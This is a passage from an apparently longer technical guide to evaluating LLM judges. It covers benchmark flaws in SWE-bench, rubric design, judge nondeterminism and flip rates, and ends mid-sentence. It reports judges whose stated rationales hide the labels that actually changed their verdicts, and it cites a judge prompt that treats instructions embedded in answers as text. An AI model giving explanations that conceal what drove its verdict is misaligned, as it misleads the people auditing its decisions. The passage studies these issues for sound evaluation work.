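Fukui, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system*, ran the nuclear-medicine test that Clegg and colleagues cite as evidence against string-based scores. They built a system that answers staff questions from a Japanese hospital's imaging manuals, and tested it with two language models and two ways of searching the manuals. Two radiological technologists and a medical physicist, not radiologists as Clegg and colleagues say, rated its answers to 100 questions. The judge scored factual correctness, and the string measures compared each answer with a reference. All the scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

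| System | People | Judge (GPT-3.5) | ROUGE | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, keyword and vector search | 84.0 | 67.7 | 40.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o, vector search only | 81.3 | 65.7 | 38.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-3.5, keyword and vector search | 69.7 | 52.5 | 46.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5, vector search only | 69.2 | 49.3 | 44.9 | 30.0 |

The judge ranked the four systems in the same order as people did, while both string measures wrongly ranked the GPT-3.5 systems above the GPT-4o systems. On single answers, however, the judge had no clear advantage. Its correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.61, depending on the system and on which of two models was the judge, and the string measures' correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.53. Both judge models are old, and the raters agreed only moderately, so the study is weak evidence about what a judge can do today.

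One of its examples shows why the string measures failed. The question was what factor converts blood glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L. GPT-3.5 answered, in Japanese, that it is 18. GPT-4o said to divide by 18 and worked through an example. The raters gave GPT-3.5's answer 0.22 out of 1 and GPT-4o's 0.78. ROUGE gave them 0.73 and 0.56, because the short answer looked more like the short reference. Multiplying by 18 would turn a reading of 100 mg/dL into 1,800 mmol/L instead of 5.6. A program that applied each answer to a reading of 100 and checked the result could have caught this.

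Programmers test software in a similar way, by running it and checking what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, takes each problem from a real request to an open-source project and uses the tests that came with the project's own solution. A model is given the request and the code but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, are flawed.

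In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the request didn't mention. One request was for pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to use type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the developers created for their own solution, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked features beyond those requested. A request about the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

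Models could also pass for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem require an edit_only parameter that the request doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. The test result was repeatable, but it partly measured what the model had seen in training.

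OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. Language-model agents investigated them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 to be broken. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its models score, but anyone can check the pylint and SymPy examples because the code is public.

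An evaluator should try a hard check on incomplete answers and on correct answers written in several ways before trusting it. Language models can help, as they did in the second audit, because noticing that a test requires something that wasn't in the request is mostly a matter of reading.

### Omission and the need for a list

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have tests that pass an unfinished fix because they don't check for the missing part. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents' review found. Similarly, a program or judge that checks only what is in a summary will approve one that omits the patient's penicillin allergy. It needs a list of what the summary should contain to detect the omission.

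An evaluator can use both code and a judge to check whether a summary of a patient's record is complete. A program can list the allergies, current medicines and recent test results from structured fields in the record. The judge then answers one closed question about each item, such as "Does the summary mention a penicillin allergy?", and may recognise paraphrases that a string search would miss. The program counts the answers.

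Fox and colleagues found that their judges did little better than chance at finding omissions. They first tried simpler remedies. They changed the wording, the criteria and the answer format, combined several votes, and used software to optimise the prompt. These changes affected how readily the judges flagged notes, but in practice the judges got no better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Giving the judge a list of concrete facts produced about a third of the eventual improvement, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact produced the rest.

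A list is less useful if the judge doesn't go through it item by item. Verma and colleagues describe a request for the growth rate of bacteria in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life. The plan left out the call that predicts shelf life. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the correct sequence in its prompt but still gave the plan full marks for order, explaining that the growth rate correctly came before the temperature.

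Even with a separate verdict on each fact, Fox and colleagues' method caught only 24.6 percent of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent. It failed when a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but appeared elsewhere. In another study Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors, so human reviewers may not share this weakness.

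Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same facts, their kappa was only 0.18. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more facts. Copying the list from a clinician's note isn't safe either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes against their consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since a good note can be brief.

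*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) describes a system that learned which sentences in a record clinicians tend to include, using summaries written before language models were common. It lists the sentences of that kind that a new summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method built from language models. An omission counted if at least one clinician confirmed it, and the counts don't show how many omissions both methods missed. The system may also learn to ignore whatever clinicians habitually leave out. That could easily include an old bleomycin treatment, so the hospital would still need a fixed search for it.

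## Writing a rubric whose scores can be traced

Once code has checked what it can, a judge has to score the remaining criteria by reading. The York hospital system told its judge to "penalise" inaccuracies, but not by how much. A better rubric asks small questions whose answers a person can check, and leaves the arithmetic to a program. An evaluator can write one in five steps:

1. Split the broad criterion into items with yes-or-no answers.
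2. Give each item an example that counts as a yes and one that doesn't.
3. Require the judge to copy out the passage behind each answer word for word and say where it is.
4. Have a program check that the passage is there.
5. Have the program apply the weights and add up the score.

### From a criterion to yes-or-no items

Each item should test one thing. "Is the brief accurate and up to date?" tests two, and if the judge answers no, a reviewer can't tell which one failed. A rubric-generating prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) calls for criteria that test one thing, make sense on their own and have a yes-or-no answer. It also rules out overlapping criteria, which would deduct points twice for the same mistake.

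Judges seem to agree with people more often when neither can give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, compared judges with human graders using macro F1, which gives every possible verdict equal weight and is 1 when the two always agree. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also choose a middle grade. Any coarser scale would produce some of this gain, because graders can no longer disagree about what counts as "partly".

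The judge should also assess one rubric item at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that judging items in batches trades accuracy for less computation. The judge prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) supplies a single criterion and forbids the judge to add requirements that the criterion doesn't state. It also tells the judge to treat any instructions inside the answer as text to evaluate, so that the judge doesn't pass an answer just because it contains an instruction to do so.

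Examples show where the line between yes and no falls, but there is little evidence that they improve scores. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), adding examples to one rubric raised the correlation with human scores from 0.54 to 0.59 for a GPT judge and from 0.47 to 0.58 for a Llama judge. Neither increase was statistically significant.

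Experts should choose the examples. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a model to rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five model judges disagreed. Where possible, the model added examples that all five had passed or all five had failed. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase. If all five judges misread a clause, examples chosen this way would reinforce the misreading.

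### Four items for "penalise inaccuracies"

The table shows one way to rewrite the York system's correctness criterion. The subscore starts at 1, and each yes answer lowers it by the stated amount. The deductions are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Question | Counts as yes | Doesn't count | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the brief deny a condition, treatment or device that the record documents? | Brief: "no drug-eluting stent". Record: drug-eluting stent fitted in May. | The brief doesn't mention the stent. This is an omission, which coverage measures. | 0.4 |
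| Does the brief give a number, unit or date that differs from the record? | Brief: potassium 4.2. Record: potassium 6.2. | Brief: "low oxygen". Record: saturation 88 percent. | 0.3 |
| Does the brief describe a past treatment as current, or a current one as past? | Brief: "takes clopidogrel". Record: clopidogrel stopped in March. | Brief: "took clopidogrel until March". | 0.2 |
| Does the brief mention a condition, treatment or device that appears nowhere in the record? | Brief: "has asthma". Record: no entry about asthma. | Brief: "short of breath". Record: "dyspnoea". | 0.1 |

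Suppose the brief wrongly says there is no stent. The judge answers yes to the first question and no to the others. It copies that statement from the brief and the sentence about the stent from the record, and gives the document and line number of each. The program finds both passages and calculates a correctness subscore of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Correctness has a weight of 20 percent, so it contributes 12 points. Adding the other subscores from the York system's first worked score gives 24 + 30 + 12 + 5 + 5 = 76, which is Medium. Judges may still disagree on an item, but a reviewer can now see which item it was and check the passages.

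The program should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, or it will reject accurate quotations. If it can't find a passage, it should mark the item as failed rather than change the yes to a no. Finding the passage proves only that it exists. "Drug-eluting stent fitted in May" could come from a paragraph about the patient's father, so the judge should copy whole sentences, and a reviewer should be able to open the surrounding text.

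An answer to the fourth question is harder to trace because the judge can't copy a passage that isn't in the record. A "no" to any of the questions is hard to trace for a similar reason. The judge can instead list every factual claim in the brief and copy the passage that supports each one. A claim without a passage is then a candidate for the fourth question, and a reviewer can check the others one by one. *VERDI* (2026) describes a rubric like this, with separate items for whether the source supports each claim and whether details such as dates and quantities match. Another item checks whether the text makes any factual claims. The rubric for the York brief needs this item too, because an empty brief contains no inaccuracies and would score 1.

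Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested a similar procedure called RULERS. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist once, and the software reuses it unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that evidence where it can, then adds the marks and divides the total by the maximum possible. Four items marked 2, 2, 1 and 0 give 5 out of 8, or 0.625, which rounds to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then adjusts the results to the way people use the scale.

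The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. On student essays with GPT-4o as the judge, RULERS reached 0.71, compared with 0.44 for asking for a single overall score and 0.49 for the best of the other three methods. Only RULERS had the adjustment based on 200 human scores, although Hong and colleagues report that further tests rule out the adjustment as the only cause of the gain. When a small Llama model judged summaries, RULERS did worse than an ordinary checklist, 0.21 against 0.26.

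### What to store with each score

A reviewer can trace a score only if the evaluator kept what produced it. The record of each score should hold the following:

| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Input | The full prompt as sent, including the brief and the patient's record |
| Rubric version | The exact text of the items, examples and deductions, with a version number |
| Model version | The provider's full identifier for the model, including any date |
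| Settings | Temperature, length limit and anything else that affects the reply |
| Raw reply | Everything the judge returned, before any software changed it |
| Parsing status | Whether the software read the reply as it stood, repaired it or failed to read it, and why |
| Extracts | Each passage, its location and the result of the program's search |
| Calculation | Every verdict, deduction, weight and cap, and the total |

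RULERS also stores a hash of its checklist, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. A reviewer can compare hashes to check whether two scores came from the same rubric, even if someone edited the rubric without changing its version number.

The raw reply and the parsing status matter because a judge sometimes returns output the software can't read. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, a March 2026 study by Biskupski and Kleber, reports several kinds of failure. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets, so the researchers made their parser, the program that extracts the verdict, more tolerant. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful text. Some models answered "somewhat_similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not_similar". With the longest prompt, models of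 up to 32 billion parameters commonly returned the right format for only 74 to 85 percent of the items about jailbreaks, attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training.

Programmers often write a fallback for replies in which the code can't find a verdict, so that one bad reply doesn't stop a long run. The code might return "not harmful" or a middle score of 5. The results file then contains an ordinary-looking score that no judge gave. A more tolerant parser can cause the same problem. For example, a search for "harmful" will also match "not_harmful".

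Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot replies are harmful, and the judge refuses to grade 30 of those 100 but grades everything else correctly. If refusals are recorded as "not harmful" by default, the evaluator reports that 7 percent of replies are harmful instead of 10. Dropping the 30 cases barely helps, since 70 out of 970 is 7.2 percent. The refusals aren't a random sample, because the judge is most likely to refuse the worst replies. An evaluator who records them as "no verdict" can report that the rate is between 7 and 10 percent, and can send the 30 cases to a person. A default score is also the same every time, which makes the judge look more repeatable than it is.

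### Why a rationale does not show the cause of a verdict

With a complete record, a reviewer can find the evidence in the patient's file and rerun the program to check the arithmetic. Neither check shows why the judge model answered yes, and the judge's own explanation, or rationale, may not show it either.

Biskupski and Kleber audited a subset of such explanations from three judges. They rated up to 98 percent as high quality for both GPT-4o and QwQ, an open reasoning model, and 80 to 86 percent, depending on the prompt, for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5's explanations were often too general or didn't fit its verdict. In one case, a chatbot had refused to help someone steal art from museums. Qwen2.5 wrote that the reply avoided illegal content, then that it could be misused, and gave the verdict "not illegal". The other two judges' few poor explanations came from interpreting the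 task differently from the human annotator, which suggests that the rubric was unclear.

The paper doesn't say how many explanations were audited, and it calls for further research with objective metrics. It reports that better explanations tended to accompany correct verdicts, so a poor explanation is a useful warning. But an auditor who reads a good explanation learns only that it fits the text and the verdict. Something else may have produced the verdict, possibly something the judge couldn't put into words.

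To find what caused a verdict, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added invented labels to the prompt, for example dating one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the labels and left everything else the same. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled 2025, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. For Claude 3 Haiku, the difference on stories was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either.

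Explanations also mentioned labels that made almost no difference. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations for factual answers, but swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. Someone who relied on the explanations would have missed GPT-4o's preference for recent dates and suspected Qwen3 of an ethnic bias that its verdicts barely showed. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same two datasets, also found that verdicts shifted with the labels, which the justifications never mentioned.

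All six judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. The output format also put the verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. Asking for the reason first, as the *RubricArmor* prompt does, at least makes that influence possible.

Telling a judge to evaluate specific criteria before deciding may not stop irrelevant information from changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had a language model write two summaries of the same document that differed only in wording. Five small open models compared them, first with false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software, and then with the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases when they gave them directly, and in 76 to 82 percent when they were told to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness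 and fluency first.

A third version required the judge to write notes with quotations on each criterion before giving any score. It couldn't edit these notes afterwards and had to score from them alone. Verdicts then changed in only 5 to 22 percent of cases. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text. This shifted verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when the judge gave a verdict directly, 9 to 14 points when it went through the criteria, and at most 2 points when it had to use fixed notes. Going through the criteria without fixed notes therefore made the bias towards length worse.

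The fixed notes probably look better than they are, because judges using them declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of comparisons when no labels were shown, which left fewer verdicts for labels to change. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but such pairs can't show whether the judge would notice a real difference. The study reports no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues also point out that ignoring irrelevant labels is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

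### Separating the evidence from the scoring

An evaluator who can't establish why a judge gave a verdict can still limit what might have influenced it. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting the work between two models. The first reads a response and writes notes on each criterion. The second assigns the scores using the notes, the rubric and the background to the task, without seeing the response.

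They tested this system, CreaEval, on 200 responses to a creativity exercise. Each response works through a scenario about the future in six steps, from identifying problems to writing an action plan. Two human raters had scored the responses, with a reliability of 0.84. The researchers averaged the results of four judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Agreement with human scores (quadratic weighted kappa) |
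|---|---|
| CreaEval | 0.64 |
| A small model trained on human scores | 0.47 |
| One model scores directly | 0.24 |
| One model reasons through the steps, then scores | 0.22 |
| One model writes notes and scores together | 0.21 |

Writing notes didn't help when the same model scored them in the same process. The way the first model took notes also mattered. Agreement fell to 0.49 when it couldn't carry information from one step to the next, and to 0.01 when it took notes on all six steps at once, sometimes writing just "Yes" or "No" for a criterion. CreaEval took a median of 173 seconds per response, compared with 30 for direct scoring, and used about three times as much text.

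Its best result was 0.94, compared with 0.46 for direct scoring, on a criterion that mainly checks whether a set of rankings repeats a number. A program could do that check exactly, so this result is better evidence for using code than for using two models.

CreaEval's first model also writes its notes in its own words instead of quoting the response. In one example, the first model describes a problem as "a minor issue" of "low importance", and the second gives it 6 out of 10. The first model has already done much of the judging, and a reviewer can trace the score back to the notes but not to the response. The four judges gave similar scores partly because they all read the same notes, so any mistake or omission in the notes would affect all four. A hospital would do better to have the first model copy passages with their locations, as in the stent example, so that a program can check them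 before the second model scores anything.

### What splitting a criterion can lose

Accurate statements can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a brief correctly reports a raised potassium level and a plan to use suxamethonium, a muscle relaxant that raises potassium further. The judge answers no to all four accuracy questions, so the brief scores 1 for correctness. An anaesthetist who read the two statements together would see the danger. The rubric could keep one question about the whole brief, such as whether anything in it could lead to serious harm, and a person could review the case if the judge answers yes. The answer shouldn't add points, because a favourable overall impression could then cancel out a specific error.

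The items also need weights that reflect severity. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* found that split rubrics didn't consistently agree with people better than a single overall question. It suggests this may be partly because the scores used a plain ratio of yes to no answers, which treats all items as equally important. With equal weights, denying a stent and giving a wrong date for an old blood test would each reduce correctness to 0.75.

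The deductions in the worked example give those two errors different scores, 0.6 and 0.7, but they are still crude. Two denied treatments lower the score no more than one does. A potassium level of 4.2 instead of 6.2 lowers it as much as a wrong date does, although the wrong level could lead staff to go ahead with an operation they should delay. The hospital could cap the total whenever the error is in a number that a critical rule uses. Clegg and colleagues ask developers to justify each weight with evidence and to show that a high or low score on one metric can't undermine the safety of the whole judgement.

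Splitting the answer itself into claims can also make a judge less accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared checking an answer claim by claim with applying one rubric to the whole answer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the single rubric was more accurate for all four judges, by 7 to 16 percentage points. On QAMPARI, where questions have many correct answers, it was more accurate by 2 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, checking each claim was at least as accurate as the single rubric for every judge.

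A likely reason is that nothing directs a judge checking the claims in an answer to consider what is missing, which matters most when a complete answer has many parts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DeCE, a method that separately checks whether what an answer contains is right and whether it contains what it should. DeCE agreed with experts more closely than judges that gave each answer a single score did. The four accuracy questions check only whether what an answer contains is right.

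## Measuring repeatability

A judge that scores the same brief twice may mark a rubric item "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A well-written rubric lets a reviewer see which item changed, but it doesn't prevent the change. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by sending the judge an identical prompt several times and comparing the verdicts. The test costs little and needs no expert labels.

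### Random choice of words

A judge model's reply is built from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is drawn at random. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a number *a*, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities proportional to e^(a/T), where *T* is the temperature setting. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens.

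Suppose a judge at temperature 1 gives "pass" a probability of 80 percent and "fail" 20 percent, a ratio of 4 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio to 16 to 1, so "pass" rises to 94 percent. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the original ratio, giving 2 to 1, so "pass" drops to 67 percent. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature never changes which verdict is more likely. If the right verdict is "fail", the judge gets it right on one run in five at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero.

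Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a random choice near the start can decide the verdict. For example, if the explanation happens to open with "The brief omits", the rest will probably support a fail.

Lowering the temperature removes much of this variation. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the share of runs that went against a judge's own majority verdict fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one question still split evenly at temperature zero. The experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the remaining disagreement may come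 from the order rather than noise.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Identical prompts often produce different replies, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why this happens.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of additions for every token it generates.

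A server handles requests from many users in batches and splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for the batch size. When traffic changes between two identical requests, the server adds the same numbers in a different order and gets slightly different totals. This rarely matters if one token is much more likely than the rest. But if "pass" and "fail" are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is more likely.

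Replies to the same request can vary because the server is also handling other users' requests, which the user can't control. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same replies. Engineers often attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor finishes simultaneous calculations. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this can't be the main explanation, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

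LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest source of the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that replies can change with the number and version of the graphics processors. It finds the effect especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain.

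Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace came next, written as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are true, and a judge's explanations can also differ in wording without changing its verdict. But rounding has more chances to affect the output when a judge writes a long explanation than when it gives a one-word reply.

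### Deterministic serving and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. LMSYS combined this work with SGLang, its open-source software for running language models.

Keeping the order fixed slows the software because a different order is sometimes faster for the batch. In a test with a small Qwen model on one graphics processor, the standard software produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and improving one kernel reduced that to 42, still about 60 percent longer than the standard. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the code, so newer versions may well be faster.

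An evaluator can install such software when running an open model, but not when using a provider's model as the judge. Some of these models don't even offer a temperature setting, as *Necessary but Not Sufficient* notes of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, could set the temperature to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. *MÖVE* used temperature zero and a seed with GPT-4o-mini, but its scores still varied. It notes that OpenAI's service doesn't guarantee identical replies under those settings.

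Deterministic serving would partly satisfy assurance engineers, because an auditor could rerun a judge and reproduce the stored verdict. It would also hide how close the decision was. A judge that assigns "pass" a probability of 51 percent and one that assigns it 99 percent would both return "pass" every time. To see the difference, an evaluator has to restore some randomness or read the token probabilities, if the provider supplies them.

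### A safety test with the default setting

The Japan AI Safety Institute publishes aisev, open-source code for testing whether AI systems are safe. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (June 2026), Hiroki Tamba reports that aisev called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without notice. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on items near the line between pass and fail reached about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

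Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement between repeated runs but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls to models of three tiers from two providers, under five sampling configurations. Results for one or two of seven borderline items still varied even when top_k was also set to 1, which limits the model to the most likely token.

Seven borderline items can't show what share of a whole safety test would change, and most items in a typical test are probably easier. But a few unstable items are enough to change the outcome if a system has to pass all of them. If seven items each pass on 90 percent of runs, and their results vary independently, all seven will pass on only 48 percent of runs. A developer could then fail a test one day and pass it the next without changing the system. Tamba recommends that test software report, next to the scores, how much the judge's scores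 for the same item vary between runs.

### Calculating a flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs on the same item that give different verdicts. Ten runs form 45 pairs. If eight runs say "pass" and two say "fail", each of the eight differs from each of the two, which makes 8 × 2 = 16 differing pairs. The flip rate is 16/45, or 36 percent. In general, if *a* of *R* runs give one verdict and the rest give the other:

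flip rate = a(R − a) ÷ [R(R − 1)/2]

| Verdicts in ten runs | Differing pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 20% |
| 8 and 2 | 16 | 36% |
| 7 and 3 | 21 | 47% |
| 6 and 4 | 24 | 53% |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 56% |

A judge that compares two answers can also declare a tie. If it gives six wins, three losses and one tie, then 6×3 + 6×1 + 3×1 = 27 of the 45 pairs of verdicts differ, and the flip rate is 60 percent.

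Some studies define the flip rate differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines it as the share of runs that disagree with the majority, which is 20 percent when ten runs split eight to two. Its figures are therefore lower than they would be under the definition used here.

An average flip rate over a whole test can also mislead, because it hides how unevenly the changes are spread across items. If 88 of 100 items never change and the other 12 are close to random, with an average flip rate of 40 percent, the overall flip rate is 4.8 percent. An evaluator should therefore also report how many items changed at least once and the total number of runs, because extra runs will find more items that change.

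### Four judges, ten runs each

Ayyagari, who works at Google, measured flip rates on three benchmarks that developers use to rank chatbots. Ten models answered each question once, and four judges then scored those stored answers ten times each. All four judges ran at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform, and their reported versions did not change.

On Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805), the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. A flip on MT-Bench means that the higher-scoring model in a pair changed, that a lead became a tie, or that a tie became a lead. The MT-Bench column covers only the first question of each conversation, because the judges received the follow-up questions without their context.

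| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The variation was concentrated in a minority of items. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and the average flip rate among those was about 40 percent. The other judges had similar flip rates, from 34 to 40 percent, on the items where their verdicts changed. The judges differed mainly in the number of such items.

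Haiku's low rates don't prove that it is an inherently steadier judge. Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes of the variation, which might include the provider sending requests to different hardware as well as rounding. The platform may also have reused some stored replies, which would make any judge look more repeatable, and may have done so more for some judges than others. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one could have raised or lowered its flip rate.

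The flip rate also depends on what the judge is comparing. In a pilot study, Haiku compared two Gemini models, and its flip rate was about 2.9 percent, more than 20 times its rate in the main Arena-Hard test. The pilot used another reply format and only 80 questions, but the closer contest probably explains much of the difference. The main test's reference was an early version of GPT-4, which modern models usually beat easily. A hospital therefore has to measure the flip rate on its own briefs, including some that score close to a grade boundary, rather than take it from a chatbot benchmark.

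#### Replies without a verdict

The pilot also shows how unreadable replies can interfere with the measurement. In one part of it, about 24 percent of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Haiku's. Ayyagari attributes this to replies that repeated the same text until they reached the length limit, and suspects that the small reasoning allowance was the cause. For the main test, Ayyagari required a structured reply with a separate field for the verdict, and at least 99.8 percent of verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark.

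Ayyagari left unreadable replies out of the flip rate. Replacing them with a fallback verdict can make a judge look more or less repeatable. If seven of ten runs return "pass" and the software can't read the other three, the seven readable runs agree completely. Recording the other three as "fail" would make 21 of the 45 pairs differ, a flip rate of 47 percent.

#### Judge noise and the choice of questions

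Gemini's rankings barely changed between runs, although single verdicts did. Its top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. The errors mostly cancelled out over hundreds of questions. The order changed only between models with close scores. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick ranked above Llama 3.3 70B in six runs and below it in four, and their average win rates were 39.6 and 39.3 percent.

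A ranking can be unstable even when the flip rate is very low. On Arena-Hard, Haiku changed only about one verdict in 800 between runs, but its top five differed in at least 36 percent of pairs of runs. Two models were nearly tied for fifth place in its ranking. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51 percent of pairs.

Ayyagari then asked how much of the uncertainty in these rankings came from the judge and how much from the particular questions in the benchmark. A computer simulated new benchmarks by drawing questions at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and picking one of the ten runs for each. If the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models stayed ahead in fewer than 95 percent of these simulations, Ayyagari counted the two as indistinguishable. Ten models have nine pairs of neighbours. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, the results were:

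| What varied in the simulation | Indistinguishable neighbours |
|---|---|
| Only the judge's runs | 3 of 9 |
| Only the questions | 6 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 |

Most pairs whose order was uncertain because of judge noise were already uncertain because of the choice of questions. Across all seven completed combinations of a judge and one of these two benchmarks, adding judge noise to the choice of questions made the order of at most one more pair uncertain. The rankings would have been almost as uncertain with a perfectly repeatable judge. Making them more certain would take more questions, since running the judge again would help little.

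### Choosing the number of runs

The right number depends on whether the evaluator needs a verdict on one item or an average over many. For one item, an evaluator can take the majority verdict of several runs. If a judge returns a verdict 80 percent of the time, the chance that it wins at least three of five runs is:

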